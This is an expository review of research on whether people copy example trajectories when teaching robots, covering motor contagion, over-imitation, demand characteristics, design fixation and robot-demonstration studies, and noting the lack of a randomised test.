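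Vasalya, Ganesh and Kheddar (2018), in *More than just co-workers*, found a far weaker influence when they told people to ignore the robot. Participants tapped back and forth between two circles at a comfortable pace while a humanoid robot did the same task opposite them. Where the robot was fastest, the median slope of the participant's tap time against the robot's was 0.017. At that rate, a robot that took a second longer over each tap would slow each of the participant's taps by about 17 milliseconds. Participants' questionnaire answers suggested they had not noticed any influence.

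The influence disappeared when the experimenters covered the robot's head and torso so that only the moving arm was visible, and also when the whole robot was visible but moved like an industrial machine. Vasalya and colleagues added seven participants after looking at their early results, which raises the risk of a false positive. Their overall result is strong enough (p = 0.0002) that this probably doesn't fully explain it, but each comparison between conditions included fewer than 20 people.

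Both robot experiments measured contagion through speed or tempo, and neither reports whether people pick up the height of a robot's path, which matters most for a task such as carrying a cup over a laptop. People might ignore the timing of a bare robot arm and still remember how high it went. On the available evidence, though, an arm that moves like a machine is one of the least contagious things a participant could watch. The influence could be stronger if an experimenter shows the trajectory by guiding the arm by hand, because participants then also see a human movement.

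### From pointing to teaching

Robot teachers also have an objective to pursue, whereas pointing too high took Forbes and Hamilton's participants only a little extra effort. Having an objective does not necessarily prevent imitation. Forbes and Hamilton describe an experiment in which Cook and colleagues told pairs of rock-paper-scissors players to win as often as possible. The players drew as often as chance would predict when both wore blindfolds, but more often when only one did. Other researchers have found that people imitate in games even when it costs them money. These results don't show how much a reward for keeping a cup low would reduce an influence on its height.

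If the scene hasn't changed, imitating an optimal trajectory has no disadvantage for the participant. Contagion would then raise the robot's score even if the participant had understood the objective poorly.

A delay between watching and moving could weaken the effect. Griffiths and Tipper's participants moved within seconds of watching, and Roberts and colleagues chose a gap of only half a second between movements to give priming a good chance of appearing. Someone teaching a robot may watch the optimal trajectory, then listen to instructions or practise with the controls before demonstrating.

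Whether contagion carries over to a joystick depends on why it occurs. If watching a movement prepares the same movement in the watcher's own arm, a joystick should block most of the effect, because tilting a stick is a different movement from lifting a cup. If people instead remember where the object went, they could reproduce its path with any device. Roberts and colleagues' stylus experiment is the closest to this situation, but it cannot settle the question because participants were repeating their own hand movements, not following someone else's.

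Lifting a heavy robot arm higher than necessary takes more effort, which should discourage participants from doing it. But an arm that is already moving gives them another movement to watch. Losey and colleagues' participants, for example, saw and felt the arm follow the wrong path while they corrected it. Any contagion could have shifted their movements towards the robot's wrong path as well as towards the right one.

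The one-fifth figure is more likely to overstate than understate the effect of motor contagion in robot teaching, because it comes from people watching a human, in the part of the range where they responded most. It may also include some deliberate copying. If a participant reproduces most of a robot trajectory they were shown, the cause is probably something other than motor contagion.

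## Why people copy a path on purpose

A participant who reproduces nearly all of a shown trajectory probably does so on purpose. They may believe that every part of the movement matters, think the experimenter wants exactly this path, or want the study to go well. None of the experiments below involved teaching a robot, but they give some idea of when each motive is strong.

### Steps that visibly do nothing

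Adults will copy steps even when they can see that the steps achieve nothing. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, had people use a magnet-tipped probe to get a slip of paper out of a transparent box. The quick way is to open a small door on the front and put the probe through the hole behind it. The long way starts with five extra steps: removing two bolts from the top, then pushing the probe through the hole beneath them and striking a false ceiling three times. The experimenters said only "watch this" and "now it's your turn".

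In one set of conditions, 36 people watched two women each open the box the long way. They then performed an average of 3.7 of the five unnecessary steps, and only 11 per cent used the quick way. The average was above 4 when at least one of the women stayed in the room and 2.8 when both left. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about twelve people per condition, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Another 48 people saw each way once. They averaged 1.0 unnecessary steps, and 65 per cent used the quick way.

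Another 31 students saw the quick way once and the long way three times, and still performed 2.8 unnecessary steps on average. An experimenter then pointed to a second, nearly identical box and asked each student to check whether the reward was inside, because the next participant would be using it. The students now performed almost no unnecessary steps (averages of 0.5 and 0.1 in the two groups). McGuigan and colleagues conclude that adults understand how the box works and copy the unnecessary steps to conform to what most people around them have done.

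Other things had also changed by the time the students believed the study was over. They had already opened a box themselves, and the request to check for the reward gave them a goal, which "now it's your turn" had not. An instruction such as "keep the cup low and away from the laptop" also gives a goal, and might reduce copying for that reason alone.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. They put a similar box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor opened it with unnecessary steps, laughed at the note inside and walked off. Of 100 people who opened the box after watching her, 84 performed some or all of those steps, compared with 18 of 121 who had watched nobody. The subgroup sizes in the paper imply that 25 of the 35 adults who watched her did so.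 People also copied how she moved the bolts, with 78 of the 84 who removed them pushing or dragging them as she had.

The comparison was not fully random, because visitors who reached the box before the demonstration could start went into the control group. That hardly explains a gap between 84 and 15 per cent. Whiten and colleagues doubt that social pressure caused the copying, since nobody had asked these visitors to do anything and the woman they copied had gone. They think people copy everything when an object is new to them, assuming the steps have a purpose, and drop the useless ones later.

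The two studies offer different motives for copying, but their results are fairly consistent. The zoo visitors were facing an unfamiliar box, while the students who abandoned the extra steps had already opened one. People may be slow to drop the extra steps as they gain experience, though. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, a study of adults and children, participants performed 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box and still performed 38 per cent on their third. Someone who gives a robot three demonstrations could include the same unnecessary steps in all of them.

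Psychologists have mostly used studies of children to debate whether people copy unnecessary actions because they misread what causes the result or because they are following a social norm. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, review 54 studies and find evidence against either explanation on its own. In one experiment, children who copied an unnecessary action were more likely to call it "silly" afterwards, so they had not mistaken it for a useful one. In another, children copied actions on a second container when an intact bridge joined it to the one holding the reward, but not when the bridge was broken. The bridge should not have mattered if they were only following a norm. *A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* also concludes that neither explanation is sufficient.

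Puzzle-box studies are also an imperfect guide to how people copy trajectories. Hoehl and colleagues limit overimitation to copying extra actions that contribute nothing, and treat copying an inefficient way of doing something necessary separately. A needless swing in a cup's path is the second kind, because the cup has to cross the table anyway. The swing is also much harder to recognise as needless than a probe hitting a ceiling. Someone who has never used the robot arm may reasonably assume that it swings out because a joint can't bend any further.

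### What a shown path tells a reasonable participant

A participant can also copy without having misunderstood anything. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) suggest that overimitation results from children's growing grasp of causal and social constraints. In Hoehl and colleagues' account of this view, a child who watches someone tap a box, open it and take out a reward has to decide what the activity is. It could be getting the reward by any method, or getting it in this particular way, which would make the tap part of the task. A participant who watches the optimal trajectory and then takes the controls has to make the same decision.

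People may pay more attention to the path when they already know the goal. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult moved a toy animal into a house using a distinctive style of movement. Children who already knew that the house was the animal's home were more likely to copy the style. They seem to have assumed that the adult was showing them something new, and they already knew the destination. If adults reason similarly, explaining the objective and then showing a trajectory, as Li and colleagues did, could draw attention to details of the path that the explanation left out. One would expect the explanation to draw attention away from those details instead, and both effects may occur.

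The example of the vase, where passing on the left earns the same reward as passing on the right, shows how little suspicion it takes to make copying sensible. Suppose the participant thinks there is a one in four chance that the experimenter cares about the side, with left and right equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/8. An experimenter who doesn't care would show either side at random. Once the participant has seen the arm pass on the left, the probability that the experimenter wants the left is

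(1/8 × 1) / (1/8 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 1/4.

The chance that the side matters at all is still only one in four, but the participant can now rule out that the experimenter wants the right. Going left is no worse for the participant and may be what the experimenter wants, so they might as well do it. They should go left even if it is slightly worse for them. If ignoring a real wish for the left would be as bad for them as losing £4, copying is worthwhile as long as it is less bad than losing £1.

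Repetition strengthens the inference. If the participant sees the arm pass on the left three times, and believes that an experimenter with no preference would have chosen a side separately each time, the probability that the experimenter wants the left rises to 4/7, or 57 per cent. Replaying one recording three times should not have this effect, but participants may not realise that they are seeing the same recording.

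Participants can pursue the assigned objective by copying the path's height, because the height, unlike the side on which the path passes the vase, indicates how that objective balances height against distance from the laptop.

### Following an agent that wants the same things

In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) tested whether people choose whom to copy by working out what others want. They recruited 150 adults in the UK to play a computer game in which players crossed a grid one square at a time and finished each level by reaching a coloured gem. The gems were worth different numbers of points, and players lost one point for every step. Players earned £1.05 plus a penny for every five points, so a wasted step cost them a fifth of a penny.

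The experimenters gave each player one of two reward functions, which set the value of each colour of gem. Before taking their own turn, players watched two simulated agents cross the same level. One agent had the player's reward function and the other had the alternative, and each always took the optimal trajectory for its own. In the first two levels, players knew what the gems were worth and could see which agent went for the gems they wanted.

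The researchers then withheld information to give players a reason to copy. For 72 randomly assigned people, they hid the gems' locations in levels 3 and 4 and introduced new gems of unknown value in levels 5 and 6. The other 78 watched two new agents and the original pair choose among new gems, without collecting any themselves. This showed them which new agent shared each original agent's tastes. In levels 9 and 10, these players watched only the new agents, then had to choose among gems of unknown value.

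| Levels | What players did not know | Agents they watched | Players closer to the agent with their own reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Where the gems were | Original pair | 63 of 72 in both |
| 5 and 6 | What the gems were worth | Original pair | 50 of 72, then 55 of 72 |
| 9 and 10 | What the gems were worth | New pair | 52 of 78, then 41 of 78 |

Chance would put half the players closer to each agent. Every result except the last was clearly better than that.

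In levels 3 and 4, players needed the agent's path because its direction was their only clue to where the right gem was. In levels 5 and 6, they could see all the gems, so the agent's choice of goal helped them instead. Level 9 suggests that some people will also follow a stranger whose tastes match those of an agent they have reason to trust. In each case, copying could earn them points.

The experiment can't show whether players copied an agent's route or only went to the same gem. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured the distance between the player and each agent at the same moment, averaged it, and counted the player as following the agent that was closer on average. A player who took a different route to the same gem would usually have counted as a follower. The agents also took no unnecessary steps, so players had no needless detours to copy.

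There are other reasons for caution. In their written explanations, 53 people mentioned choosing at random, and they averaged 131 points, compared with 156 for the rest. Only 16 of the 78 people in the second condition mentioned following the new agent that resembled the old one. Players might also have thought one agent was better at the game, although the instructions said the agents were equally capable.

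Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that players did no better than chance in level 10 because some were curious about the gem they had passed up in level 9. If so, points and payment did not fully replace the players' own motives with the assigned reward function.

A participant in a robot study who is told that the trajectory they are shown is optimal for the assigned objective is, in effect, watching an agent with the same reward function. If they don't understand how the objective weighs height against distance from the laptop, they are in much the same position as players who didn't know what the gems were worth, and following the agent is their best way to earn the reward. A participant can therefore copy because they have adopted the assigned objective, without understanding it well enough to pursue it on their own.

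### Helping the experiment along

Participants often do what they think an experiment calls for, even when the task seems pointless. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches and said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, while they were still working. In another version, the instructions on cards were to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and continue, and participants tended to persist for several hours. Afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These informal trials had only three or four people per group, so they are examples of compliance and not a measure of it.

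Orne argued that volunteers want to be "good subjects" whose behaviour supports the hypothesis, and that they look for cues to what it is. He called the sum of these cues the demand characteristics of the experiment. The procedure itself can be a cue. If an experimenter gives the same test before and after a treatment, participants will guess that their answers should change. Showing participants the optimal trajectory just before their turn is a strong hint about what they should do. Orne believed that people respond to such hints largely unconsciously, so this kind of copying is only partly deliberate. He also suspected that obvious hints can backfire, because participants who notice them try hard to be honest.

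Later experiments suggest that the effect is small on average but hard to predict in a new study. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated explicit demand cues. These cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But the likely range for a new study ran from 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis to 0.89 in favour of it.

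In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some participants, chosen at random, each study's hypothesis. This changed what people believed about the hypothesis, but not how they divided money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a group. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also find that the potential impact of these effects is limited, and they consider good design normally enough to deal with it.

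These results are reassuring about the danger that participants will act on a guess about the hypothesis, which is a different danger from copying. The hypothesis in a robot study is usually that one learning method works better than another. A shown trajectory does not reveal which method that is, but it does reveal how the experimenter would carry the cup. Most people also have views about money and moral dilemmas, which may help them resist a hint, but few have a view on how high a robot should lift a mug. McGuigan and colleagues' students went from copying about half the unnecessary steps to almost none when they thought the experiment had ended. That change is far larger than the meta-analysis would suggest, although the students' greater familiarity with the box must account for some of it.

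### When an example crowds out other ideas

A participant who has no wish to copy may still fail to think of anything else. Jansson and Smith (1991) called this problem design fixation. They found that designers who had seen an example solution kept reproducing its features, including the flawed ones. Telling them to avoid specific flaws did not reduce the effect, but Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) found that a similar instruction eliminated it.

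Examples can also improve people's designs. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced fewer kinds of idea and more ideas related to the examples. However, their ideas were more novel, and the more they copied, the better their solutions tended to be. People benefited most when the examples were few and uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example encourages people to search one area thoroughly instead of moving between many. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, similarly propose that some examples restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them.

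Showing participants one optimal trajectory might help them teach a robot well, but this is hard to test. If the scene does not change, any accurate copy of that trajectory will score well, so a link between copying and quality is expected. Such a link is more informative in studies of designers, who can copy a bad example.

People's solutions can resemble an example without being caused by it. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* discusses the possibility that examples reduce variety because they use up the likely solutions before people start looking. The trajectory shown to participants in a robot study could likewise be the obvious one, in which case many would have produced it without an example. Only a comparison with a group that had not seen it could show how many.

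### When the scene, the wording or the price changes

These explanations come apart only when the conditions change. The table gives the response that each would lead one to expect.

| Why the participant copies | The laptop is gone | "This path is one of several good ones" | Copying costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| They think every detail is necessary | Keeps copying unless the detail now looks useless | Copies less | Keeps copying, since leaving out a necessary step would seem worse |
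| They take the path to be the proper way | Keeps copying | Copies less | Keeps copying if the cost is small |
| They infer that the experimenter wants this path | Keeps whatever they think the experimenter wanted, such as the height | Copies much less | Stops when the cost outweighs the risk of disappointing the experimenter |
| They want to help the study succeed | Does what the change seems to call for | Could copy less, or take the hint and vary the path on purpose | Copies less if they think the study is about earnings |
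| They can't think of another path | Keeps copying until they notice a better one | Changes little | Changes little until they notice a better one |

Telling participants that another good trajectory exists may reduce copying less than expected. Hoehl and colleagues report that five-year-olds who were alone in a room, and had been told they could get the reward any way they liked, still copied unnecessary steps. They dropped these steps after an adult who engaged with them demonstrated the efficient way. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children also become choosier about whom they imitate once they know of several solutions. Adults who saw both ways of opening McGuigan and colleagues' box performed about a quarter as many unnecessary steps as those who saw only the long way. Showing participants a second good trajectory would therefore probably reduce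 copying more than telling them that one exists.

By Orne's argument, an experimenter who changes the scene by removing the laptop in front of the participant is also hinting that the demonstration should change. A participant who first copied the path to be helpful may take the hint and lower the cup without having thought about the objective. Someone who keeps to the old path could be copying for any of the other reasons in the table.

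Evidence on whether people still overimitate when it has a downside comes mainly from children, and it is mixed. Hoehl and colleagues describe children who repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they stuck to an inefficient method. But children copied an unnecessary step less often when it made the experimenter lose a valuable item. The gridworld experiment charged adults a fifth of a penny per step, but it provides little evidence on this question because following the right agent saved steps.

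In the cup example, if an experimenter paid £1 for every 0.1 of reward, a participant who stayed at the middle height after the laptop had gone would forgo £1.80. Someone who copied as a precaution should stop copying to earn that money, unless disappointing the experimenter seemed worse than losing it. But a participant who doesn't realise that the lower path now pays more has no reason to change, however high the rate.

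## What happens when robot teachers are shown an example first

The people in those experiments were opening boxes, playing games or adding up digits. A few researchers have instead studied robot teachers, varying what they watch or read before they start. None of these researchers aimed to measure unwanted copying, and one group wanted people to copy.

### Asking people to match an earlier operator

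Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, trained robots to imitate demonstrations without inferring a reward. Each robot learned a policy, a rule that turns what it senses directly into its next movement. Such policies perform worse when demonstrators have different habits. To pick up a nut and put it on a peg, one person moves across the table and then down, while another moves down and then across. Both ways work, but a policy trained mostly on one and slightly on the other can mix them up and fail. In one simulated task, a policy trained on 50 of an operator's demonstrations succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time. Adding another 50 from the same operator raised this to 54.3 per cent, while adding 50 from the least compatible operator instead lowered it to 27.3 per cent.

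The researchers therefore designed a procedure to make newcomers move like the first operator. "Informed" users practised the controls, watched five of the first operator's runs, and then had to demonstrate in a similar way. An indicator showed green while their actions were compatible with the first operator's and red when they were not. "Naive" users practised the controls and then demonstrated without further prompting.

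The indicator depended on five neural networks trained on the first operator's runs, which predicted the next action at each moment. If the networks disagreed with one another, the situation counted as new and any action was acceptable. If they agreed, the user's action received a compatibility score of

M = 1 − min(d²/λ, 1),

where d is the gap between the predicted action and the user's, and λ is a threshold. In the task with a round nut, λ was 0.35, so a squared gap of 0.07 scored 0.8, and a squared gap of 0.35 or more scored 0. When more than about 5 per cent of the actions in a demonstration scored 0, the system rejected it. The user then saw the three worst stretches next to a similar run by the first operator, and tried again.

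Gandhi and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In simulation, 16 people, half of them naive and half informed, put the round nut on a peg, and four people opened a drawer and put a hammer inside. Another four guided a real robot arm by hand to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on the first operator's runs alone and on those runs plus each group's demonstrations.

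| Task | People | First operator only | With naive demonstrations | With informed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg | 4 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

On average, naive demonstrations made the policy worse in every task, and informed ones made it better. In the nut task, six of the eight informed users improved on the first operator's 13.3 per cent success rate, compared with one of the eight naive users. A t-test on the sixteen individual success rates gives p ≈ 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. In the egg task, the first operator always tilted the pan forwards. Some naive users tilted it sideways, and the policy trained on one such user's demonstrations drifted sideways and failed.

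The lengths of people's demonstrations are more direct evidence of whether they moved more like the first operator, which a better policy alone doesn't prove. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | First operator | Naive | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 87.3 | 95.9 (12.5) | 88.9 (6.8) |
| Hammer | 174.6 | 185.5 (34.3) | 174 (8.7) |
| Fried egg | 306.5 | 263.7 (10.3) | 278.3 (8.9) |

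In the nut and hammer tasks, informed users' demonstrations were almost as short as the first operator's. But the first operator was proficient, and people would also have produced shorter demonstrations if they had only become more skilful. The egg task is better evidence of imitation because the first operator's style took longer than the one people chose for themselves. Informed users lengthened their movements and closed about a third of the gap, which extra skill would not normally lead them to do.

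That is a modest shift for people who were told to match the example and had a live indicator and compulsory retries. But length is a crude measure, since two equally long demonstrations can follow different paths. The rise in success from 30 to 85 per cent suggests that people picked up the parts of the style that mattered for the policy.

### Separating the example from the feedback

These results can't isolate the effect of watching the five runs, because informed users also had the indicator and the retries. The rejection rule makes demonstrations look more alike even if users learn nothing from the examples, since only demonstrations that pass enter the data.

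Gandhi and colleagues also tried removing incompatible actions from the naive demonstrations afterwards. This barely helped, with success rates of 9.7 per cent for the nut and 22.0 per cent for the hammer. Removing those actions therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and informed users must have moved differently. They could have learned this from the runs they watched, the red light, or having to try again.

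The order of the conditions is also a problem in the hammer and egg tasks, because each person gave five naive demonstrations and then five informed ones, so they had more practice by the time they saw the example. The researchers assigned people to groups at random only in the nut task. One of the four people in the hammer task did slightly worse with the example and feedback than without.

A smaller test was closer to the studies in which participants correct a moving robot. People watched a robot attempt the nut task, took control when it seemed stuck or mistaken, then handed it back. They again did this first without the examples and feedback, then with them. The published results list four people, of whom three did better the second time and one did much worse. The average success rate was 25.7 per cent both times. Gandhi and colleagues observe that the robot needed help only at a few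 critical moments, such as picking up the nut. An example of the whole movement may matter less when people step in so briefly, although four people are far too few to establish that.

People found it only slightly harder to adopt someone else's style. Averaged over the three tasks, they rated the informed procedure 0.30 points more mentally demanding and 0.20 points harder to succeed at, on five-point scales. If matching an example takes so little extra effort, participants in other studies have little reason not to do it.

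Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure treats the first operator's preferences as correct. If the first operator pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same, whatever they prefer. They chose tasks in which people were unlikely to care about such differences. In a study of how well a robot learns what people want, the same steering would remove the differences that the robot is supposed to detect.

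Their users were also complying with the researchers' request when they matched the first operator. The results show that people can take on an example's style under strong guidance, but not how many would do so after an instruction such as "keep the cup low and away from the laptop".

### Watching an expert divide up a task

An example can also teach people something more general than a path. In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022) studied how people divide a long task into pieces that a robot can reuse. Participants guided a robot arm by hand to mix soil from pots of sand, manure and lime. They recorded and named each piece, then put the pieces in order on a screen.

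How people divide a demonstration determines what the robot can do later. Someone who records a whole mixture as one piece teaches the robot only that recipe. If they record "scoop and pour sand" as one piece, the robot can vary the number of scoops, but it will scoop air if the pot moves. Recording the scooping and the pouring separately solves both problems. Gopalan and colleagues called this a sufficient division. They tried five participants' recordings on ten tasks, seven of them new to the robot. The robot solved three tasks with undivided recordings, seven with recordings that combined scooping and pouring, and all ten with recordings that separated them.

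Few people found a sufficient division on their own. In an experiment with 28 people, only 10 divided the task at all on their first attempt. After reading instructions that used cooking eggs as an example, 24 divided it, but only 7 produced a sufficient division.

In a second experiment, 24 people first taught the robot without help. Half then watched a video of someone teaching a related task, which was to touch blocks in a set order. The other half received written instructions with diagrams and watched the robot act out the consequences of their own teaching after an experimenter moved the sand and the bowl. The experimenters had staged these consequences in advance. Finally, everyone watched a video of an expert teaching part of the soil task itself.

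| Help | People | Sufficient division |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (first experiment) | 28 | 25% |
| Video of a related task | 12 | 25% |
| Robot acting out the consequences | 12 | 58% |
| Expert video of part of the same task | 24 | 100% |

Participants always saw the expert video last, after teaching two rounds with the same pots, so practice must explain some of the improvement. But practice alone is unlikely to have taken the block-video group from a quarter of participants to all of them in a single round. The expert video's advantage over the staged consequences is less certain, because Gopalan and colleagues do not list it among their statistically significant differences.

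Participants copied the expert's method. They could not have succeeded by replaying a path from the video, because the experimenters moved the pots between demonstrations and the video covered only part of the task, so people had to work out the rest. They may not have understood the method, since someone who saw the expert scoop sand and then pour it could treat lime the same way without knowing why the task was divided there. People who saw the related video had to apply the method from touching blocks to scooping soil, which was a bigger step, and most didn't manage it.

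### When the lesson carries over

People did make that kind of leap after more experience. Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, had 28 new participants teach a robot four household tasks: packing a box, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine. Participants watched an expert video about each task only after they had taught it, then moved on to a different task, so they could not simply repeat what the expert had done.

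Their divisions still improved. Scores rose from the first task to the second (p = 0.006) and were also higher in the third and fourth tasks than in the first. Teaching also took less time. Moorman and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, so an easier task at the end cannot explain the trend.

They also compared soil mixing in this experiment with the earlier one, where participants had just watched the expert soil video. People who did the soil task first did much worse than that group. Those who did it second or fourth did about as well, to within a tenth of the scoring scale, and the result for those who did it third was inconclusive. The finding that some groups matched the earlier one is less certain than the general improvement, because each of the four task orders had only seven people and the comparison spans two separate experiments.

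Moorman and colleagues attribute the improvement to experience, but everyone in the experiment both practised and watched the videos. *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, a shorter account of the experiment by Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, mentions that participants never saw what the robot had learned from them. Practice could have taught them that short, reusable pieces save work, but it could hardly have taught them that their recordings would fail when a pot moved, because they never watched that happen. They probably learned that from the videos, including an introductory one that explained how to divide up making an omelette.

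People can therefore improve after seeing an example without copying it. These participants applied a principle from one task to another where there was no path to repeat. Similarly, a participant in a reward-learning study who watches a robot arm carry a cup could learn how to balance height against distance from the laptop, and apply that balance elsewhere.

But the expert videos made the principle much easier to find than an example trajectory does, because they listed the pieces to record and demonstrated how to record them. A participant who watches an arm carry a cup has to work out which parts of the movement matter.

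### A video about the controls

*Teaching People How to Teach Robots* (Cakmak and Takayama, 2014) compared a video with other instructions more cleanly, but the video was about operating the robot. Thirty people programmed a two-armed robot by moving its arms and speaking commands. All had a one-page manual. Ten also had a step-by-step written tutorial, and another ten had a video, under four minutes long, of someone working through the tutorial's steps.

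More people in the video group succeeded at each of the four test tasks, which were folding a towel and moving a pill bottle in three ways. They also programmed the first task faster than people with only the manual. One person in the video group asked for technical help, compared with four in the tutorial group and eight in the manual group. The video may have helped partly because people paid more attention to it. All ten people watched it to the end, but only two of ten finished the tutorial.

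The video group used the command for undoing a mistake an average of 4.2 times, against 1.8 in each of the other groups. Cakmak and Takayama suggest that the other groups were less aware of the command because it came last in the manual and late in the tutorial. The video group may have been imitating what they watched, but an example can also change what people do just by letting them know that something is possible.

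The experiment cannot show whether seeing a task performed affects how people demonstrate it, because every participant saw all four tasks performed. The experimenter demonstrated them in the robot's workspace before leaving participants alone with the robot. The researchers instead varied how participants learned to use the controls.

### Changing the words instead of the example

If wording alone could change how people demonstrate, experimenters might be able to convey an objective without showing a path. The evidence that it can is mixed, probably because the two relevant experiments changed very different things.

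Scott, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *On the Ability to Provide Demonstrations on a UAS*, asked 90 people to fly a small drone through an obstacle course. They told half that the drone was expensive research equipment and half that it was a cheap toy, expecting the first group to fly more slowly and make fewer errors. They analysed the second of three flights and found almost identical times, 31.5 seconds for the "expensive" group and 30.7 for the "toy" group (p = 0.5), and no difference in errors. Age made a far bigger difference, with people under 30 finishing almost 11 seconds sooner than older people.

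Instructions may still affect demonstrations despite this result. Both groups had the same route and the same objective, to finish as quickly as possible without hitting anything, and the price of the drone added no information about either the route or the objective. Scott and colleagues also recorded only times and errors, so they could not have detected whether one group stayed farther from the obstacles.

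In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran an online experiment in which 211 people helped plan a route across a grid for a character called Elfie, who wanted a cookie on the far side and had to avoid holes. The researchers told a random half of participants that the ground was stable and the rest that it was slippery. Everyone had the same goal, but the best route depended on the ground. Elfie can safely walk along the edge of a hole on stable ground, but she might slide in on slippery ground, so a longer route is better there.

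Participants then gave three kinds of feedback on Elfie's plans. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, or placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan a new route. For each kind, Shaheen and colleagues measured how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for stable ground and for slippery ground. They found that the text changed how dangerous people thought the edges were, and that this belief affected their feedback. This held for all three kinds of feedback and for pictures of both grass and ice.

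So people can turn a verbal description into a different route without first seeing that route. This is encouraging for experimenters who would rather not show participants the optimal behaviour, but this description was unusually easy to act on because it concerned a single fact about the world with two possible values. The weights of an objective are much harder to put into words.

Shaheen and colleagues knew that participants might simply do as they were told, so they described the ground instead of telling people which route to take. But their warning that Elfie could slip if her plan took her past an edge came close to telling people which route to avoid.

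The researchers also had participants draw a route of their own before giving feedback on any of Elfie's, partly so that seeing her plans would not bias their demonstrations. They collected another set of demonstrations at the end, after participants had seen many plans, but left it out of the analysis to avoid order effects. Comparing the two sets would not isolate the influence of the plans, because participants had also read the new information about the ground in between. The researchers considered this bias worth preventing, but their precaution does not show how large it is.

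### Whether people would have moved alike anyway

People might make much the same movement without an example, because it is the obvious one or because the controls leave them little choice.

The naive users in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments did not settle into the first operator's style by themselves over the five or ten demonstrations that each person gave. In the hammer task, the standard deviation of their demonstrations' lengths was 34.3, about four times the figure for informed users. It was nearly twice the informed users' figure in the nut task, but only slightly larger in the egg task.

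Professional operators may become more alike with time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of robot data collection, describes six operators who at first handled between about 180 and 400 items an hour. After five to seven weeks, they handled between 790 and 1,030. The fastest operator was about 2.2 times as quick as the slowest at the start and 1.3 times as quick at the end. Collection logs also suggest that beginners tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators more often move several at once.

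These figures suggest that operators improve in the same direction, but not necessarily that they come to move the robot the same way. Two operators can handle the same number of items an hour while one swings the arm left and the other swings it right. Participants in reward-learning studies also usually spend an hour or two with a robot, not several weeks, so the beginners are a better guide to those participants' behaviour.

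The Maniformer team also measured how much needless movement carries over from demonstrations to the trained policy. Policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90 per cent of the extra path length, but only 45 per cent of the extra jerkiness. When detours made up 80 per cent of the data, the robot took 29 per cent longer. The team was concerned with detours caused by awkward equipment, such as delayed video, but a policy that imitates movements gets no information about why a detour is there. If a teacher copies a pointless swing from an example, a robot trained this way will probably reproduce it.

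### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have shown the optimal trajectory to a random half of robot teachers and compared the rewards learned from each half. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this test.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Random assignment | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, nut | Example runs with live feedback and retries, or practice only | Yes | Success of the policy, length of demonstrations |
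| Gandhi and colleagues, hammer and egg | The same | No, example always second | The same |
| Gopalan and colleagues, second experiment | Kind of help, ending with an expert video | Not for the expert video, which everyone saw last | How people divided the task |
| Moorman and colleagues | Number of tasks taught and expert videos watched | No group without videos | How people divided the task, teaching time |
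| Cakmak and Takayama | Manual alone, or with a tutorial or video about the controls | Separate groups, but everyone saw the tasks performed | Success, time, requests for help |
| Scott and colleagues | Drone described as expensive or as a toy | Yes | Flight time, errors |
| Shaheen and colleagues | Ground described as stable or slippery | Yes | Routes that people's feedback favoured |

The nut experiment comes closest to testing how seeing an example affects what people demonstrate. Its researchers randomised who saw an example and collected full demonstrations of a movement. But they also asked people to match the example, added feedback that enforced the match, and trained a policy instead of inferring a reward. Estimating how much people copy without being asked would require subtracting the effects of the instruction, the indicator and the retries, none of which anyone has measured separately.

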